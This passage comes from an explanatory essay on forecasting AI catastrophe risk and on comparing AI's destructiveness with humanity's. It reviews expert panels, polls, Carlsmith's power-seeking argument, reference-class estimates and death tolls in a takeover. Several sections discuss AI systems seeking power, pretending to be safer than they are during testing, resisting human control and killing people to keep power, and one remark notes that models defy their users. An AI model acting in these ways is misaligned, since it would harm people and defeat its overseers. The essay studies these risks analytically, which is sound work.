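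Subtracting the first column from the second doesn't reliably give the median estimate of the risk without AI. Suppose three people put the risk from AI at 1%, 5% and 9%, and the risk from any cause at 10%, 6% and 12%. The medians are 5% and 10%, a difference of 5 points, but the three people's own differences are 9, 1 and 3 points, with a median of 3. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by calculating AI's share of the risk for each person before taking the median. The experts' median share of risk attributed to AI was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

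### Why this is not the chance that AI is less destructive

Suppose one person held the panel's main beliefs for 2100, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Suppose also that people would cause every catastrophe that AI doesn't, and that whichever of the two caused a catastrophe would do more harm than the other. AI would then be more destructive in 5% of possible futures, and people in another 5%. The forecasts don't show which would do more harm in the remaining 90%, where there is no catastrophe, so the chance that AI is less destructive could be anything from 5% to 95%.

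To narrow that range, forecasters would also have to estimate ordinary harm. People kill about 660,000 people a year, so if AI killed only a few thousand a year in those quieter futures, the chance that it is less destructive would be near the top of the range. That chance would be much lower if a growing share of wars and crimes counted against AI because people used it to carry them out.

The panel considered catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, a definition that leaves some cases unclear. Some participants argued that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. A nuclear war that began after an AI gave a president bad advice could be counted as either an AI catastrophe or a non-AI one.

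Even a perfect forecast of this kind would describe AI in a world that people mostly run. People have armies and nuclear weapons, while today's AI has only the access people give it or that it obtains against their wishes. AI could cause fewer catastrophes than people this century simply because it had less power, and still do far more harm than people if it had the same power. Forecasters would need to estimate how much harm each would do if it were in control, and no panel appears to have asked them to.

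### Whether AI would decide better than leaders

Pollsters have asked the public something closer to that comparison. In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public involvement in decisions about AI, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than those representatives. Many respondents therefore trusted chatbots more without agreeing that AI could make better decisions.

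The Collective Intelligence Project's published figures are not entirely consistent. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than *local* representatives. The difference might come from the word "local", from another round of the survey, or from someone attaching the figure for trust to the wrong question. The lower figure is safer to use because the project and the press report both give it for the same wording.

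At a workshop on AI and democracy, 57 participants voted on 33 statements, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. They disagreed most with the statement that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. Some may have objected to the stated reason rather than the prediction.

A person might expect an AI to make better decisions than a minister about how to spend taxes and still fear that it could kill everyone. In September 2026, the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries about that danger for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 55% to 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that an average of 12% thought it almost certain. In the United States, 17% chose "almost certain", 20%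 a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026).

These answers can't be turned into probabilities, because one person's "moderate" might mean 2% and another's 30%. They do show how much the form of a question matters. The public seems more alarmed than the experts when choosing among words, but in the expert panel's numerical estimates, the public put the chance of AI causing an event with 50 deaths at only about half the experts' figure.

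### A percentage that was not a probability

The panel's first report contained an error of this kind. Experts were asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress. The original version reported their answer, 23%, as the chance that progress by 2030 would match that scenario. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, that the figure was a predicted share of votes.

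The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, expects 15% to choose it anyway. The average expected share is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

The forecaster should then answer 30%, even though they put the probability of rapid progress at 20%. Someone certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 15%.

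The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The panel penalised the square of the error, so the best answer was the average, 30%. If it had penalised the size of the error, the best answer would have been the median, 15%, because the forecaster expects that share in four cases out of five. Few people would work this out during a long survey. At least one participant later said he had answered as if the question were about his own probability, and others probably did the same.

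The institute sensibly asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. After the criticism, it corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. But nobody can tell how many participants answered the question as written, so the 23% figure remains hard to interpret. A better survey would ask for each person's own probability first and then the expected vote.

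In the eighth round, participants gave the *probability* that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all their non-physical tasks at a reasonable cost. The median expert said 80%, though this figure depends on how the panel would vote.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

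Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions with earlier deadlines. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters gave roughly a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The superforecasters' larger error on that question is some reason not to rely on them alone for the speed of AI progress, despite their good record in other subjects.

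People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 forecasters made for the end of 2025. Most expected AI to surpass people at every task fairly soon, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| What they predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
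| Score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Score on software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They were fairly good at predicting test scores and worse at predicting effects on the world. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. One such event doesn't prove that 30% was wrong, but their written reasons show that many did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and they were mistaken about that.

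Later forecasts have had similar trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI can finish 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

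### Whether that accuracy carries over to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe depends on how fast the forecaster thinks AI will improve and how dangerous they think it will be as a result. The track records mainly test the first belief. The panel's figures give a rough idea of how much correcting that belief would change the forecast. They put the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who gave the rapid one a 40% chance would put the overall risk at 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%. Raising that chance to 80% would increase the risk to 8.4%, and raising it to 100% would increase the risk to 10%.

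If the panel underestimated progress, its 5% could therefore be too low by about a factor of two, or possibly more if progress is even faster than in the rapid scenario. The record can't show whether the 10% itself should be 1% or 50%, because nobody has been able to score a forecast of that kind. Partly for this reason, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) objects to using such numbers at all.

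There is little sign so far that people who expected faster AI progress are consistently right about its dangers. In Epoch AI's review, forecasters who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. They had no advantage even in predicting the next year's test scores, which should be much easier to predict than a catastrophe.

Better information about today's AI is also unlikely to settle the matter by itself. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on a popular podcast. Optimists and pessimists about the danger to humanity's existence disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what the technology can do now and agree that extinction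 would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects defences to improve along with AI, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks that people would have no second chance after a failure.

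## Estimates built from steps and from similar past cases

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about today's AI but expect opposite outcomes, so they must disagree about the steps in between. Some writers list such steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Others look for similar events in the past and count how often they ended badly. Both methods let one person produce a probability without a survey, but the answer can change more than a hundredfold depending on how that person lists the steps or chooses the past events.

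### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate built from steps is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He asked how likely people are to lose power permanently to AI by 2070. He had in mind AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. He divided the question into steps and gave each one a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

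| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
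| 6. This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems, and was unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safer than it was. He gave the fourth 65% because once dangerous but useful systems exist, the least careful developers will probably use them and pressure the rest to follow. The fifth is lower because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of losing control of the world.

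He called the result unstable. Using low values for every step gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. His best guess also moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new probabilities for the steps.

Treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the others unchanged would raise the product to 9.9%. That change is reasonable now that companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But if powerful AI arrives decades before 2070, developers have less time to make it safe, which is a reason to raise the probability of the third step as well.

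### The same steps in other hands

In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith collected risk estimates from twelve reviewers, most of whom used his steps. The lowest overall estimate, from the philosopher David Thorstad, was 0.00002%, or about one in five million. The highest, from Nate Soares, was above 77%. The median was about 3% and the mean about 17%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same steps. The table gives the superforecasters' medians and some of the reviewers' answers, in per cent.

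| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
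| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people could build such AI. Nearly all of the gap between their estimates comes from the third and fifth steps, where Thorstad's numbers are 400 and 80 times lower, a combined factor of 32,000.

Only the sixth step compares AI with people, because losing power to AI is a catastrophe only if AI would use it worse than people would. Aschenbrenner gave this step a 50% probability. He expected AI that escaped control to have values only subtly different from the intended ones, and perhaps better than human values. The superforecasters gave it 40%. Combining their figure with Carlsmith's estimates for the other steps gives an overall probability of about 2%.

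The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The two figures can differ without either being a mistake because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians, so multiplying published medians can give a total that the group would reject. When Good Judgment asked about the danger more directly, the same forecasters gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two numbers multiply to 2.4%, though with a later deadline.

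### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65% because he thinks this way of estimating is biased downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the bias the "multiple-stage fallacy". People rarely give any step more than about 90%, and six steps at 90% multiply to only 53%. Adding ten irrelevant conditions at 99% each cuts the answer by about a tenth.

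People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, testing, regulation and early warnings have all failed, and whatever made them fail may still be there. A forecaster who estimates the fifth step while picturing today's world will set its probability too low. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, reported that his estimates for the steps implied a probability of 0.4%, when he would have expected a couple of per cent, and he accepted that the method might have lowered his figure.

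The standard example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him about even odds at each and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, but one bad forecast doesn't discredit a method, as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of visitors who continue from each stage of a sale to the next, and the results are fairly accurate. However, they can check each stage against thousands of customers, and there is no comparable data for an AI catastrophe.

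Carlsmith replies that some events do need many things to happen, and that a single overall guess can hide this. As a partial test, he rewrote his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also accepts that his total is a lower limit even on his own numbers, because AI could take power without following all six, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

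### Listing ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive. The science might be too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy us. People might ban the research needed to make it that powerful. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any AI with the goal of destroying us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

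| Chance that each safeguard works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% |
| 10% | 0.9⁴ = 66% |

The three philosophers find a serious problem with each safeguard. A permanent scientific barrier is unlikely because so much money and talent is going into AI. A ban would have to hold everywhere, but each country would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI would compete with people for resources and have reason to resist their control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. They conclude that 90% confidence in every safeguard is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%.

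Their total is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they consider the next few thousand years, rather than the period to 2070, and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of personal freedom as destruction. Over thousands of years, a ban has far more chances to collapse, but people also have more time to learn how to build AI safely.

Both methods multiply probabilities, but one tends to give higher answers because people apply their doubts to different claims. Suppose a cautious person gives only 30% to any specific claim about the distant future. If they list four steps to disaster, the probability of disaster is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If the same person lists four ways to survive, each fails with probability 70%, and the probability of disaster is 0.7⁴, or 24%, about 30 times higher.

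But if the two lists describe the same events, the person has contradicted themselves. As Cappelen and colleagues note, denying any premise in an argument for disaster creates a survival story. "Developers will fail to control AI" and "developers will control AI" can't both have a 30% chance. Carlsmith avoided this contradiction when he restated his argument as six ways to escape disaster. Their probabilities are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, which are his original numbers subtracted from 100%, so the risk is still about 5%.

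Soares and Lifland would list what has to go right for humanity to be safe. If a good future needs four things, and each has an 80% chance given the others, humanity has a 41% chance of getting all four and a 59% chance of failure. Lifland argues that avoiding disaster until 2070 is too low a goal, because the danger continues until humanity reaches a state in which the risk is very small. He also thinks Carlsmith's framing gives too little weight to the number of developers, any of whom could make the fatal mistake.

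An estimate will also be too low if someone forgets a route to disaster, and too high if they forget a way to survive. For example, adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25% in the table to 3.1%. An author can reduce these errors by estimating the same event in all three ways and finding out which numbers make the results differ.

### What happened in similar cases

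A reference class estimate uses past events instead of imagined steps. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compares superhuman AI with several kinds of past event and uses each to calculate the probability that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

| AI as an example of | Average estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A new species more intelligent than the others | 6.7% | 67% |
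| An invention that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| A product that may have a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| An AI system like those in use by 2023 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| A known threat of extinction, such as an asteroid | 0.005% | 0.06% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest, and the estimate can also vary greatly within one class. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only example of a newly intelligent species, the rate is 50%. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and Freitas-Groff found no evidence that they have wiped out other species. Spreading the same extinctions over the eight living species of great ape lowers the rate to about 6%, and spreading them over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%.

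The estimate from inventions depends heavily on an assumption made before counting any of them. No invention has caused human extinction, but a rate of zero would mean that none ever could. Freitas-Groff therefore starts as if there had been half an extinction in one earlier trial. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated rate is 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 6.3% for seven threatening inventions and 0.6% for 81. These are almost exactly the ends of the range for this class, so the result also depends largely on which inventions count as threatening.

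Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts the problem but thinks the exercise still shows what a person has to believe to reach a given number. To put the risk well above 10%, a person has to rely mainly on what humans did to other animals. Putting it below 0.01% requires treating AI like an asteroid, even though an asteroid doesn't plan or respond when people try to stop it.

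Human history is the most relevant of these classes to whether AI would be less destructive than people, but it counts against both humans and AI. The worse our treatment of other species looks, the higher the apparent rate at which newly powerful species destroy weaker ones, and the more reason there is to fear a more intelligent successor. But people, unlike mammoths, have the advantage of designing the newcomer.

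The survey also estimates the share of resources now available to people that AI would control. The averages are 16% to 26%, far above those for extinction. On this evidence, a large transfer of power is much more likely than human extinction. Humans have similarly taken over a lot of land from species that still exist.

### Why the average and the middle differ

Freitas-Groff combines the classes into one figure, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average used. A weighted arithmetic mean, which is based on adding the estimates, gives about 4%, while a weighted geometric mean, which is based on multiplying them, gives about 0.03%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Alex Bates, 2022) argues that every estimate built from steps has the same problem.

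Suppose disaster needs two steps, and the evidence for each points equally to a probability of 1%, 10% or 100%. There are nine equally likely combinations.

| Chance of disaster | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

The median is 1%, but the mean is 13.7%, because one combination in nine makes disaster certain. If either step has a 1% chance, the total can't exceed 1%, however likely the other step is.

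Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps close to Carlsmith's, but set no deadline and assumed that people do build human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, choosing one person's answer at random for each step. The geometric mean of those forecasts was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concludes that the risk is probably low but might be terrifyingly high.

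Despite this conclusion, 18.7% is closer than 1.6% to the right figure for calculating expected deaths, because they depend on the mean, which counts the high-risk worlds in full. This is a separate question from which average gives fair betting odds, which Bates acknowledges people can dispute.

Even the mean depends on whether the steps are linked. Bates's simulation may combine an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next. But whatever makes AI hard to build safely could also make it hard to stop. If both steps in the example always had the same value, the total could only be 0.01%, 1% or 100%. The median would still be 1%, but the mean would rise from 13.7% to 33.7%.

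### How many people would die in a takeover

Carlsmith's total is the chance that people lose power, and many of them could survive that loss. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reached his expected death toll of about half of humanity by considering the causes of death separately.

Greenblatt thinks the largest cause of death after an AI takeover would be industrial growth. An AI that covered the planet with factories and power plants would kill everyone unless it had some reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight reason, either because it cared a little or because another civilisation that cared might pay it to spare them. He gives a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, since the AI might be in a hurry, be racing other AIs, or neglect to act on it. The chance that people are spared is therefore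 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. He estimates that most people would die in the other 25% of takeovers, including 15% in which everyone would.

An AI might also kill people to win or keep power. If industrial growth does not wipe out humanity, Greenblatt expects about a quarter of people to die this way on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because an AI might actively want people dead or drastically altered. If these three dangers were independent, the chance of avoiding extinction would be 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to his estimate of 25%.

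The estimate depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10% to 15%, and thought training was among the least likely reasons it would. A developer who managed to teach an AI real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing 85% with 12% in Greenblatt's first calculation cuts the chance of surviving industrial growth from 68% to about 10%.

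In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly total extermination. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny number alive, as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance of something in between. He puts expected deaths in a takeover at around 89% of people.

| If AI takes over | Greenblatt | Levin |
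|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone or almost everyone dies | 25% | about 78% |
| Expected share of people killed | about 50% | about 89% |

Part of the gap seems to come from what Levin and Greenblatt each count as a takeover. Levin's 89% follows if the 29% and the 8% cover all takeovers and about half of people die in the second group. Greenblatt also includes takeovers in which almost nobody dies, which this calculation leaves out.

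Levin expects extreme outcomes mainly because he thinks people would fight back rather than let an AI boil the oceans, so the AI would either lose early or decide to remove the threat completely. He adds that defences often hold until they suddenly collapse, as when a pandemic fills the hospitals and patients who could have been saved start to die. He also compares a takeover to air accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between. He doubts that a rogue AI would calmly consider how little it would give up by sparing people, since today's models tend to defy their users when the models themselves are behaving irrationally.

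The argument about resistance is the most persuasive of these, at least for an AI that people can still hurt. An AI with overwhelming power could disarm people without killing them. The comparison with air crashes is weaker, because passengers share one cabin while people are spread over a planet. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans and then subsided, so a disaster can end before it kills everyone. But an AI, unlike a plague, might look for survivors.

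### Putting the comparison together

A forecaster could use estimates like these to compare a world with advanced AI to one without it. The example below compares deaths over 50 years in a world of 8 billion people. It counts all deaths from violence and takeover, whoever is to blame, so the forecaster doesn't have to divide them between an AI and its user. Every probability in the example is invented.

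| Situation | Outcome | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | Ordinary violence | 95% | 33 million |
| | The same, plus a nuclear war | 5% | 1,033 million |
| AI under human control | Less violence | 60% | 20 million |
| | More violence | 35% | 50 million |
| | More violence, plus a nuclear war | 5% | 1,050 million |
| AI takeover | Few people die | 30% | 10 million |
| | Half of humanity dies | 40% | 4,000 million |
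| | Everyone dies | 30% | 8,000 million |

The 33 million is the present rate of about 660,000 violent deaths a year multiplied by 50. The 10% chance of takeover is well above what one would infer from the expert panel's median for an AI catastrophe, though not all takeovers are catastrophes by the panel's definition.

The expected deaths are:

- People without AI: 83 million.
- AI under human control: 82 million.
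- AI takeover: about 4,000 million.
- All futures with AI: 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 4,003 = about 474 million, or 5.7 times the figure for people without AI.

The chance that AI leads to fewer deaths comes from comparing each outcome with AI to each outcome without it, treating the two as independent. If people keep control, "less violence" always means fewer deaths than in the world without AI, and "more violence" does only when the world without AI has a nuclear war. This gives 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.05, or about 62%. If AI takes over, it causes fewer deaths only in the 30% of cases where few people die. The overall chance is 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 59%.

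On these inputs, AI would probably be less destructive than humanity, but its expected destruction would be almost six times as great. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs each result depends on.

| Change | Chance that AI leads to fewer deaths | Expected deaths with AI, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.7 times |
| Takeover has a 1% chance | 61% | 1.5 times |
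| Takeover has a 30% chance | 52% | 15 times |
| Takeover kills few people in 90% of cases and half of humanity in 10% | 65% | 1.4 times |
| Takeover kills everyone in 78% of cases and half of humanity in 22% | 56% | 9.5 times |
| Controlled AI has a 90% chance of reducing violence | 84% | 5.6 times |
| Controlled AI has a 30% chance of reducing violence | 33% | 5.8 times |
| Nuclear war without AI has a 1% chance | 57% | 11 times |
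| Nuclear war without AI has a 20% chance | 63% | 2 times |

The chance that AI is less destructive depends mostly on whether it reduces ordinary violence while people control it, because people keep control in 90% of these futures. Expected deaths depend mostly on how likely a takeover is and how many people it kills, less on the risk of nuclear war without AI, and hardly at all on whether AI reduces ordinary violence. Two people could therefore agree about takeover and disagree about whether AI will probably be less destructive, or the reverse.

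Some of this pattern reflects how widely the table varies each input. Its thirtyfold range for takeover is wide, but narrower than the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. The inputs may also be linked, since governments reckless enough to start a nuclear war would probably be careless with AI too. The calculation counts only deaths, so a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count as a success. The whole model could also be wrong.

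Controlled AI could offset some risk of takeover if it prevented the worst human disasters. With the starting inputs, controlled AI hardly changes expected deaths, so AI would cause fewer expected deaths than people alone only if the chance of takeover were below about 0.03%. That limit would rise to about 1.3% if controlled AI eliminated the danger of nuclear war and the futures that would have had one had less violence instead.

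## Whether a probability means anything for an event without precedent

The worked example in the previous section gave a 59% chance that a world with AI would have fewer violent deaths than one without it. Even if every input were well founded, it would be unclear what that number means, because humanity will develop advanced AI only once, so nobody can count how often it turns out less destructive than people.

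### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. If 400 of the 1,000 balls in an urn are white, the probability of drawing a white one is 40%. This definition works badly for events that happen once. If someone tosses a fair coin once and then melts it down, it has landed heads in all of its tosses or none, so its probability of heads would be 1 or 0. By the same reasoning, the chance that AI is less destructive than humanity would be 1 or 0, and an estimate of 59% would be wrong.

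Some frequentists assign probabilities to events without precedent by imagining endless repetitions. For AI, these would be endless histories in which people develop it, but the probability depends on what stays the same in each history, which could be the companies, the laws and the training methods, or only the laws of physics. The mathematician Richard von Mises refused to apply probability to single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes his view that "probability of death" has no meaning for one person. Insurers can estimate how many people in a large group will die this year, but each person belongs to many groups with different death rates.

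On the other main view, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, which a person can have about a one-time event as well as about a coin toss. Bruno de Finetti, another mathematician, defined it by the single price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet on the claim. Two people can have different credences even if neither has miscounted anything.

Some philosophers think evidence supports a claim to a definite degree, just as the clues in a murder case can point more strongly to one suspect whatever the detective believes. If so, there may be a correct probability that AI is less destructive than humanity, given what people know now. But there is no agreed way to calculate it.

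### What the betting argument proves

Someone whose credences break certain rules can be sure to lose money on bets. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 that AI would be less destructive than people and 0.6 that it would not. That person would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first claim is true, and another 60 cents for the same bet on the second. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the person spends $1.20, gets back $1, and loses 20 cents. If both credences were 0.4, the person would sell the two bets for 80 cents in total and have to pay the buyer $1.

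A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey used such bets to argue that rational credences must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The argument needs one theorem showing that anyone with incoherent credences is open to a Dutch book, and another showing that nobody with coherent credences is. Without the second theorem, people with coherent credences might be open to one too.

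Betting on extinction would make no sense, because the winner could not spend the money. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not anyone places it.

Another argument for coherence does not involve money. Under the squared penalty that many forecasting tournaments use, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation receive a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each receive a penalty of 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case.

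Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. If one person is 99% sure that AI would be more destructive and another is 99% sure that it would not, both can be coherent, but at least one is badly wrong. If AI turns out less destructive, a credence of 0.01 in that outcome and 0.99 in its opposite give a total squared error of 0.99² + 0.99², or 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent pair. We can use the betting argument to find a contradiction between credences, but not to decide which credence to change.

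Ramsey thought that a good credence should usually match a frequency. For example, the best credence that a yellow toadstool is poisonous is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are poisonous. This brings back the problem that the degree-of-belief view seemed to avoid, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency.

### Equal odds and how to divide the possibilities

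With no past cases to count, a person might use the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. If AI can be either less or more destructive than people, each possibility gets 1/2. Adding a third possibility, that AI is about equally destructive, lowers each to 1/3. Splitting "more destructive" into killing millions, billions or everyone lowers the chance that AI is less destructive to 1/5, without any new evidence about AI.

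The same reasoning gives a die a 1/2 chance of landing on 2, since it will land on either "2" or "not 2". SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* gives the standard answer, which is to divide "not 2" into five cases, each as likely as a 2. That works because a die has six similar faces, but there is no natural way to divide the future of AI into similar cases.

Using a continuous scale doesn't help, because the probability still depends on what is assumed to be equally likely. In a well-known puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and the question is how likely a cube is to have sides of at most half a foot. The answer is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. Similarly, suppose people cause 1 unit of harm and AI would cause between 0.01 and 100 units. If every amount in that range is equally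 likely, AI has only about a 1% chance of being less destructive. If each tenfold range (0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, and so on) is equally likely, the chance is 50%.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a question should give it equal odds, so even a meaningless question like "are bloxors greeblic?" gets 50%. The 2024 podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls this view insane. If someone gave 50% to each of the claims that AI is less, equally and more destructive than humanity, the probabilities would add up to 150%. That person would pay 50 cents for a $1 bet on each claim, spending $1.50 to get back $1. Alexander could answer that a person who knows that only one of the three claims can be true is no longer totally uncertain. But everyone knows at least that much about the comparison between AI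 and people, so his rule wouldn't apply to it.

### Counting possible minds

Some arguments that AI is dangerous treat all possible minds as equally likely. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes all the humans who have ever lived as a single tiny dot in an enormous space of possible minds. If an AI's goals could come from anywhere in that space, and only a small corner is compatible with human survival, nearly every AI would seem dangerous. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current methods could give AI an enormous variety of goals.

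The share of dangerous minds depends on what we count. Nearly all capable agents with randomly chosen goals may be dangerous, but nearly all random computer programs would crash and hurt nobody. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares this to drawing a random line across a circle, where three reasonable ways of choosing the line give three different probabilities that it is longer than a certain length. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made.

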